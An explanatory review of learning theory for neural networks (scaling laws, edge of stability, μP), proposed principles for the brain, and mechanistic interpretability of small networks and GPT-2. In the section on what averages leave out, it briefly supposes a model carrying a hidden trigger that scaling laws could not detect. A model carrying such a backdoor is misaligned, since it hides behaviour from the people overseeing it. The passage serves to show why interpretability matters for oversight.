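Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the formula's accuracy by fitting it to 302 training runs and predicting others. The average error was 0.77% within the range of model sizes and data it had been fitted to, 1.48% for larger models, 1.98% for more data and 2.46% for seven runs well beyond the range in both. Some of the error arises because the formula adds its two terms, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. The measurements contradict this. Videau and colleagues raised the sum to a fitted power, which roughly halved most of these errors, but the error for the seven distant runs hardly fell, to 2.31%.

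These percentages make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because E, which no amount of training can remove, makes up 92% of the loss at Chinchilla's scale. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calculates from the DeepMind data that the rest of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times as much compute. An error of 2.46% in the total loss therefore corresponds to roughly a factor of eight in compute. The paper also fitted the data exponent separately for each model size and got values from about 0.3 to 0.6, so using a single β is an approximation.

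The data may not determine the constants either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the alternatives gave predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. This is partly because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But in a synthetic example, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. A forecast that far out can succeed, and Marin Community cites a report of laws that extrapolate 300-fold, but the same data may have supported a different forecast equally well.

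A deeper theory would calculate the constants instead of fitting them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) do this for the exponent that applies when data is the limiting factor. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding text gets longer. They then calculate the exponent from these measurements, using a formula with no adjustable constants. The result closely matched the exponent they found when they trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on a collection of simple stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both collections are tiny compared with the training data of commercial models, and no theory yet predicts the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

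### The edge of stability

A second regularity concerns the path that training takes. The loss can be treated as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. In a valley of curvature c, the height at distance x from the bottom is ½cx², and a gradient step of size η moves the weights from x to (1 − ηc)x. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the weights further from it than before. With a step size of 0.5, the limit is a curvature of 4, so the distance halves with each step at a curvature of 3 and grows by half at a curvature of 5.

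*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that during successful training, the curvature in the network's most sharply curved direction rises to the limit of about 2/η and stays there. The loss then jitters from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. In the same experiments, reducing the step size partway through a run made the curvature immediately start rising again, and it stopped at the new limit. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows a three-layer network, trained on small photographs with a step size η of 0.5, whose curvature levels off close to 4.

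The valley floor is not a perfect parabola, which keeps the oscillations from growing without limit. Simon and colleagues explain that the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter parts of the landscape, which reduces the curvature again. Theorists can now predict the path of the weights quite closely for networks trained on all their data at every step.

Language models are trained on a small batch of data at each step, with a more elaborate learning rule. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds a correction factor to the 2/η limit for other learning rules. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models with up to 787 million parameters. At many points during training, they replaced the real loss landscape with its best local parabola and simulated training on it at different step sizes,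 after correcting for directions that curve downwards. In one run, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size but became unstable at 1.2 times, so the model was training very near the limit. Most of their measurements gave similar results. The effect disappeared when the batches were very small, or when the step size was very small, as it usually is by the end of training.

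Engineers get less from this than from scaling laws, but they do learn that the step size affects which solution training finds, as well as how fast it finds it. Many researchers suspect that flatter solutions work better on new data, but nobody has established why they sometimes do. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary on Simon and colleagues by a researcher in the field, suggests that flatness will turn out to be a stand-in for some more fundamental property.

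### Moving settings from small models to large ones

The best step size for a small model is usually too large for a wide one. A neuron in a wide layer adds up more inputs, and a training step tends to shift its weights so that their effects add up too. If the layer becomes eight times as wide and each weight moves as far as before, the neuron's sum can change about eight times as much. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules that compensates for this. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) gives a typical version, in which engineers find the best step size on a model of width 128, then divide it by m for the main weights of a model m times as wide. A step size of 0.0028 on the small model becomes 0.00035 at width 1,024. Other μP rules adjust the starting weights and the output.

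The theory predicts that the best base setting hardly changes with width, so engineers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced the method. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), its experiments transferred settings from a 40-million-parameter model to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the search cost 7% as much as training the large model. Developers can often afford to train their largest model only once, so they need to choose its settings beforehand.

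The rules are less dependable when something other than width changes. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* moved settings from a 12-layer model to image classifiers of similar depth, where they worked well, but a much deeper model learned poorly. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer training runs need smaller peak step sizes, and used a separate rule to correct for length. The mathematics also strictly applies only as width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues concede that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

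### What the averages leave out

All of these laws describe aggregates. A loss of 1.97 is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and models can reach the same average in many different ways. If a hidden trigger raised a model's loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average would rise by only 0.00001, hundreds of times less than the error of the best scaling law. A developer could therefore predict the loss perfectly without knowing that the trigger existed.

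The laws also don't identify the algorithm a model uses. Theorists have built solvable models of networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), but interpretability researchers had already examined such networks and worked out what they do. Knowing how a model was trained sometimes lets researchers predict particular behaviour, such as GPT-4's counting errors. But they made that prediction by thinking about which texts people write, and could not have derived it from an equation for the loss.

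Simon and colleagues accept these limits. They say the theory should not try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world. Some people doubt that any theory is possible after decades of trying. Simon and colleagues reply that theorists have only recently had so much to measure in modern networks, that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They agree that a theory of whole language models is a long way off, but think that theories of individual parts are already useful. They answer sceptics who want a theory of data instead by saying that we need both. Others expect AI to solve the problem first, but Simon and colleagues think that humans working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, and that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can read themselves.

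*Quick paper review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, finds their case for some theory stronger than their case for a broad or useful one. It argues that the field has so far mostly explained what experimenters already knew. It accepts μP as an exception but says engineers could have found μP's rules by trial and error or from a toy model. It also objects that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a way to audit one.

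The complaint about usefulness is partly right. Scaling laws have guided very expensive decisions, but people found them by fitting curves, and theory does not yet fully explain them. Cagnetta and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against the complaint, because their formula gives an exponent from the text alone, without fitting it to any training run. The complaint about algorithms is correct, but it applies more to the paper's title than to its programme, which leaves the study of algorithms to interpretability.

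A commenter on the review drew a different lesson from the theory's weak record with the largest models, suggesting that the missing explanation may lie in the data. The reviewer replied that generalization also depends on the learning procedure, and asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* is more hopeful about the field but reports no satisfying theory of data so far. The closest candidate it names assumes that only one direction in the input matters, and language is far more complex than that.

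## Principles proposed for the brain and how they have been tested

Deep learning theorists know a network's objective, learning rule and architecture, and try to predict what training will produce. Neuroscientists have the finished brain, or one that is still learning, and have to guess which objective, learning rule and architecture produced it. In 2019 Blake Richards and many colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, urged the field to focus mainly on making those guesses. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, they wanted explanations in terms of network architecture and learning instead of fine biological detail. One co-author, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, told the magazine that neuroscience tends to be descriptive because describing is easy, and that mathematical theories could help with the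 question of why.

A proposed principle for the brain is useful only if it predicts an observation that could have come out differently. Neuroscientists had proposed a few such principles long before 2019.

### Sparse coding

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. Many of its nerve cells, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at one position, one angle and one scale. Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* showed that this preference follows from the general principle that a good code should describe each natural image with a few active elements out of a large set.

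They treated a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ, and minimised

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The squared term, summed over all the pixels, measures how badly the patterns reconstruct the patch. The term with λ penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, while σ only sets the scale. One of their choices for S was S(x) = log(1 + x²), which gives a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few elements than when it is spread over many. With σ = 1, S is 1.61 for a single element with an activity of 2, but it adds up to 3.57 for sixteen elements with activities of 0.5, even though the total squared activity is the same.

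Olshausen and Field trained the program on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten filtered photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The 192 patterns started as random. For each patch, the program found the activities that made E smallest, and after every 100 patches it changed the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 patches the patterns settled, and the vast majority were small, oriented and tuned to one scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells.

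Training produces edge detectors because an edge that crosses a patch changes dozens of pixels together. A code with one element per pixel would need dozens of active elements to describe the edge, and the objective penalizes each one. A single pattern shaped like the edge can describe it almost by itself, so training shifts the patterns towards shapes that recur in the photographs. The objective therefore explains the edge detectors only in combination with the structure of the visual world. The same program learned single pixels when its training images consisted of scattered pixels, and gratings when they consisted of gratings.

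Earlier attempts, such as principal components analysis, had failed. This method finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the images, but it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its patterns spread across the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble the patterns that known cells respond to. The patterns it finds in photographs also look the same as those it finds in scrambled images that have the same mix of coarse and fine detail but no edges.

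The learned patterns match those of V1 well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field claimed only that their two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, were sufficient to produce the main spatial properties of these cells. They expected several algorithms based on similar principles to produce them too. They left some questions open, including why some simple cells prefer movement in one direction and what cells at later stages of vision do. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined what the idea might mean for real nerve cells when a code has more elements than the image has effective dimensions. The patterns then overlap, and the penalty on activity forces a choice between them. A circuit could make that choice in various ways, but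 the objective alone does not determine which one V1 uses.

### Reward prediction error

Another principle concerns a learning rule. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, drawing on experiments with animals, developed an algorithm called temporal difference learning. It keeps a prediction V(s) of the future reward to expect in each situation s. When the learner moves from s to the next situation, s′, and receives a reward r, the error in its prediction is

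δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(s). It can do this at every step, without waiting to see the episode's total reward.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. γ is 1, all predictions start at 0, and the learner corrects each prediction by half of its error. On the first trial, only the juice gives an error, of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the prediction for the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the light to the pause gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the prediction for the light to 0.25. The juice now gives an error of only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the prediction for the pause was already 0.5.

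| Trial | Light comes on | Pause begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this algorithm with recordings from monkeys' midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Before training, most of the cells fired a short burst when a monkey received juice. After several days in which a light preceded the juice, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at exactly the time it was due, more than a second after the light, which would not happen if the cells only signalled pleasant events.

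To get the timing right, the model needed a separate signal for every moment after the light. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a stimulus over such periods. Much of the later argument depends on this gap in knowledge.

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presented the most serious challenge. It proposed that animals learn backwards. When a reward arrives, they work out which events have preceded rewards more often than expected by chance. Dopamine would then signal that an event has a cause worth learning. The two theories make the same predictions for the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ. In one, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine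 signals prediction errors, the response should start high and fall slightly, because the first drops should be the most surprising. Instead, it grew in every mouse. In another test, a cue stopped leading to reward. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but the cue kept triggering dopamine release well after its predicted value should have reached zero.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with their own experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time. Then some mice began to receive extra water without warning, while others received the same extra water after a new odour, C. Extra water without warning reduced both licking and the dopamine response to odour A. When odour C came before the extra water, licking did not fall, and the dopamine response fell much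 less. Jeong's model predicts about the same drop in both groups, and Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings without finding one that fitted the results.

Temporal difference learning can explain the result. The response to odour A is the jump in predicted reward when the odour appears, γV(s′) − V(s). Unannounced water makes the mice expect more reward just before the odour, so the jump is smaller. But the explanation works only if the model represents the time between trials, including the animal's uncertainty about when the next trial will start. Qian and colleagues also trained small networks only on the cues and rewards, and these developed states similar to the model's, which makes it less likely that the model's states were chosen just to make the theory work.

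The dispute has continued. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that mice may come to treat odours A and C as one kind of cue, so that every reward still follows a cue of that kind and the association survives. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, report a result that is harder for temporal difference learning to explain. Mice that received a cue and reward about once a minute needed 94 pairings on average to learn the connection, while mice that received them every ten minutes needed only 8.8. Both groups took roughly an hour and a half of training, so the extra pairings did not speed up learning. A defender of temporal difference learning could make the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but the equation for δ gives no reason to do so. The retrospective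 model does give a reason, because it learns when rewards arrive and adjusts to how often they come.

Evidence about the dopamine circuit favours the older theory. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports a finding about how the circuit computes the difference between expected and actual reward. On current evidence, dopamine probably carries something like this prediction error, at least in many tasks, but the standard learning rule around it is probably wrong or incomplete.

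### Networks that learn a task

Sparse coding accounts for the first stage of cortical vision but explains little about the later ones. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) studied those stages less directly in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They chose networks that recognised objects well, then checked whether the networks' activity resembled that of a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the highest area in the pathway that recognises objects.

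The units of such a network do not correspond one to one with nerve cells, so the researchers could not compare them directly. They recorded from 168 sites while monkeys looked at 5,760 images. For each site, they found the weighted sum of the network's outputs that best matched the responses to some of the images, then used the same weights to predict responses to images left out of the fit. The score is the percentage of explainable variance that these predictions account for. Explainable variance excludes variation between responses to repeated showings of the same image, which no model of the image could predict. If this noise made up a fifth of the variance at a site, a score of 50% would mean predicting 40% of the total.

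Among thousands of candidate networks, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict the cortex better. The best network Yamins and colleagues built reached 48.5%, nearly double the best earlier model, although they had not fitted its internal settings to brain data. A hypothetical observer that knew every object's category predicted the cortex less well, so the network had captured more than category labels. The network's middle layers predicted an earlier visual area, V4. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the task and the layered architecture were both necessary, which is the kind of explanation Richards and colleagues later called for.

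The approach has since predicted a new finding about the brain. As The Transmitter reports, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise both objects and celebrities' faces, then disabled some of its units. Some units mattered only for faces and others only for objects, much as some areas of the visual cortex respond mainly to faces. The team then tested food and expected to find no separate units for it, because nobody knew of a food area in the brain. The network did have separate units for food, and other teams have since found areas of the human brain that specialise in it.

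### Language models and the brain

In 2021 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues applied the same scoring method to language, using existing recordings of people reading or listening to sentences. Of the language models they compared, GPT-2 predicted brain activity especially well. They suggested that the brain's language areas may also be predicting the next word. HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words* (2026) reported that, in recordings from people listening to a story, later brain responses matched deeper layers of the models.

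These matches are hard to interpret. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) points out that older networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, also correlate with brain activity, as do transformers that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Researchers don't agree on which kind does best. Two systems can also arrive at similar representations by different procedures. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) cites studies where even untrained transformers scored well and others where shuffling the words reduced scores only modestly. A model could apparently get much of its score by responding to which words are present and how quickly they arrive.

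Fodor and colleagues, whose revised paper appeared in eLife in May 2026, tested this by scanning the brains of 30 people while they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences used nearly the same words in different roles. For example, swapping the two people in "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" changes who did what but keeps the same words. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar the sentences were according to a model. They then correlated the two sets of similarities.

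Across all 5,778 pairs, transformers did about as well as a model that averages the meanings of the words. On the 918 pairs with mostly shared words, the correlation with the brain was −0.204 for the averaging model, −0.045 for the transformers, and 0.070 for a model that explicitly labels who did what to whom. So the brain appeared to register sentence structure in a way that the transformers' overall representations did not.

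Even the best of these correlations is tiny, however, and people's own ratings of sentence similarity had almost no correlation with the brain data, so it is hard to be sure that the scans measured meaning. The results also don't show that transformers miss the structure. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, better than any other method, and the winning model used GPT-4 to label the roles. In its assessment, eLife called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled. The safest conclusion is that a language model can use word order without representing a whole sentence as the brain does, and that ordinary brain scores are not sensitive enough to detect the difference.

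In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) argues that transformers are worth considering as models of the brain because they are the best available computational models of language and reasoning, and because they produce complex behaviour from strikingly simple parts. The blogger concedes that many of those parts look biologically implausible and that engineers invented the architecture for machine translation. Language areas of the brain also seem to be full of feedback loops, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers for each new token.

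Some researchers have looked for a biological version of attention. In a transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it takes in. *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (2025) proposes that individual cells in the upper layers of the cortex receive keys and queries on different branches and compare them, and that the result scales the activity of deeper cells carrying the value. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) assigns a similar role to groups of cell columns in the brain's language regions. Both are what Craver calls how-possibly models, and they weaken the objection that a brain could not do anything like attention.

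Better experiments are possible. Fedorenko and her student Eghbal Hosseini selected sentences on which language models disagreed with one another and found that none of the models matched human responses to them, though the models did match human responses to sentences on which they agreed. Tosato and colleagues suggest damaging or stimulating corresponding parts of models and brains and comparing the effects, which would test the procedure as well as the representation.

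### When a principle fits too much

The main objection to the programme of Richards and colleagues is that many objectives can fit the same data. For example, networks that learn from unlabelled photographs predict visual cortex about as well as those that learn to name objects, so the success of the second kind does not establish that naming objects shaped the cortex. One can even invent an objective for any behaviour by giving the animal a score of 1 for doing exactly what it did and 0 for anything else. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* makes the related argument that no single version of reward prediction error theory covers all the observations that supporters credit to the whole family of versions.

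The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the 2000s, is the most disputed case. It holds that any living thing that persists must behave as if it were minimising

F = −ln p(o) + D,

where o is what its senses register and p(o) is how probable its internal model of the world makes that. D is never negative, and it measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes of o are from the beliefs its model implies. The organism can lower F by improving those beliefs, which reduces D, or by acting so that it senses what it expects, which reduces −ln p(o).

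Critics of the free-energy principle, which holds that animals act to minimize surprise, asked why animals do not find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. Friston and others replied that an animal's model includes expectations of food, warmth and movement, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. But if theorists can choose the expectations after seeing what the animal does, the principle fits an animal that stays hidden as well as one that explores.

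Defenders of the free energy principle largely accept that nobody could refute the principle itself. Friston compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which experiments cannot test on its own but which physicists use to derive testable equations. The corresponding theories about brains do make predictions. Predictive coding, for instance, holds that some cells carry predictions and others carry errors. In 2023 Takuya Isomura and colleagues, including Friston, built a specific model of this kind for rat nerve cells growing in a dish and used it to predict how the cells' responses and connections would change as they learned to separate two mixed signals.

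This defence is reasonable, but if a failed prediction would count only against the specific model, a successful one mostly supports that model rather than the principle. Physicists trust the principle of least action because it has led them to equations that work where rival equations fail. The free energy principle does not yet have a comparable record in neuroscience.

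## Small networks whose mechanism has been recovered

Researchers have worked out from the weights of a few small networks which algorithm each one learned in training. The most thoroughly studied case is modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed number p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights to add numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

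### The algorithm for modular addition

The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It does the same with b, then combines the two points using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The result is the point for a + b. A full turn leaves a point where it was, so the network needs no extra step to subtract p. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

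Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the frequencies that the network uses. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, and the network chooses the c with the highest score.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 sits at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, or 51.4° after a full turn, which is where 1 sits. The scores are:

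| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 3.5 with three. Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. For p = 113, one frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015, which a little noise could wipe out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. If all five frequencies count equally, though, its total is only 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

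The first evidence for this account was periodic patterns throughout the network. The table that turns each input number into a list of activations contains only six frequencies with significant weight, and later layers use five of them. Nanda and colleagues then checked the individual steps. The weights that lead from the neurons to the outputs are made up almost entirely of ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the cosine or sine of the angle for a + b accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity. Individually, 433 of the 512 neurons also roughly follow a simple formula in one frequency.

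They also used ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73). The account therefore meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand that an explanation match what happens inside the network as well as its outputs. The summed cosines leave 5% of the variation in the outputs unexplained, but this remainder seems to hurt the network's performance more than it helps.

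Knowing the algorithm also helped explain the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the network built the circular algorithm gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers. The learning rule included weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero, and the circular algorithm works with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never made the jump. So a principle, the learning rule, explains why this mechanism replaced memorising, but Nanda and colleagues could not see that until they knew the mechanism. They still could not predict when a jump would happen.

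*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. Modular multiplication seemed different, because networks that learned it used every frequency and looked much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to how researchers had labelled the numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 3 by 5, one can add their exponents, 1 and 5, and look up the sixth power, which is 1. When each number is relabelled by its exponent, the network's activity again contains just a few frequencies. A mechanism may therefore look complicated only because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms.

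### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their cosines and sines. If the points are at angles x and y, their midpoint lies on a line through the centre at angle (x + y)/2. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, so the network only has to identify the line, or the slice of the pizza, that contains the midpoint.

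To do this it must double the angle, and it can do so without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values. Writing w for 2πk/p, the scores at one frequency are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both the clock and pizza formulas are highest at the right answer, but the pizza formula's signal gets weaker as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the extra factor in the pizza formula is 0.62 for the numbers 3 and 5, and 0.22 for 2 and 5. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish their sums. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs with a weak signal on one can have a stronger signal on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one of their networks with a single circle,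 its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in that network's outputs on a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

The data, the objective and the learning rule were the same for both algorithms. Which one a network learned depended on how much it could rely on attention. Zhong and colleagues added a parameter that ranged from ordinary attention, which can multiply, to a fixed setting that treats all tokens alike. Networks near the ordinary end mostly learned the clock, and those near the fixed end mostly learned the pizza. In wider networks the switch came closer to the ordinary end, probably because wider layers of neurons can do more of the computation themselves. Some networks may mix the two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers and about a tenth of the deeper ones arranged the numbers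 in neat circles, so most of the networks used something that nobody had yet worked out.

Researchers now dispute whether the clock exists in practice. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined all the neurons that share a frequency as a group instead of one at a time, including in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both that network and a pizza network, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc that averaging produces, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The researchers conclude that both kinds of network run one algorithm and that the clock does not arise naturally. Their result contradicts the clock account of the middle step, where two points become one, but not its account of the final scores or the few frequencies. Zhong and colleagues did measure differences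 between the outputs of the two networks, so part of the disagreement is about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried a similar analysis on a real language model, studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Each of the model's 12 attention layers runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The circuit they identified contains 26 of these 144 heads.

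The researchers found the circuit by starting at the output and working backwards, using a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head passes directly to a later component with what that head would pass if the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, that head mattered to that component. They found that three heads copy the right name to the output, and four others steer those three away from the repeated name.

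Unexpectedly, two heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. When the researchers switched off the three copying heads, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in the circuit.

The researchers measured the model's preference for the right name as the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. The whole model averages 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. With every head outside the circuit switched off, it averages 3.10, or 87% of the original. But when the researchers searched for mismatches, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09. They also left the layers of ordinary neurons running and did not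 explain them, although the model cannot do the task with all but the first of these layers switched off.

The explanation did predict a way to make the model fail. If the circuit avoids repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Predicting such failures is the practical benefit Craver expects from knowing a mechanism, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

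Later work has kept the circuit's outline but changed its details. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) recovered most of the same heads automatically but missed one and found another in its place. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which examines whether circuits explain a model's errors as well as its successes, also revises the list of heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers switch off parts of the model. Wang and colleagues had described a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads, which is a different test from cutting individual connections.

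The size of the circuit also depends on how much of the behaviour it must reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, for an ordinary model on the same task, recovering 85% of the behaviour took 1,000 connections, 90% took 4,000 and 95% took 16,000. Reproducing the last few per cent may therefore require most of the mechanism. A model trained on deliberately difficult inputs (adversarial training) needed only 2,000 connections to reach 95%.

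### Training a network to be readable

In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and features may overlap in the same neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent both during training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At each step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

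The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they froze some parts of the model at their average activity and searched for the smallest set of remaining parts that could reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

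The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which closing mark the network predicts.

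Another circuit, with 7 parts and 4 connections, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model omit the outer closing bracket. In tests, the model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

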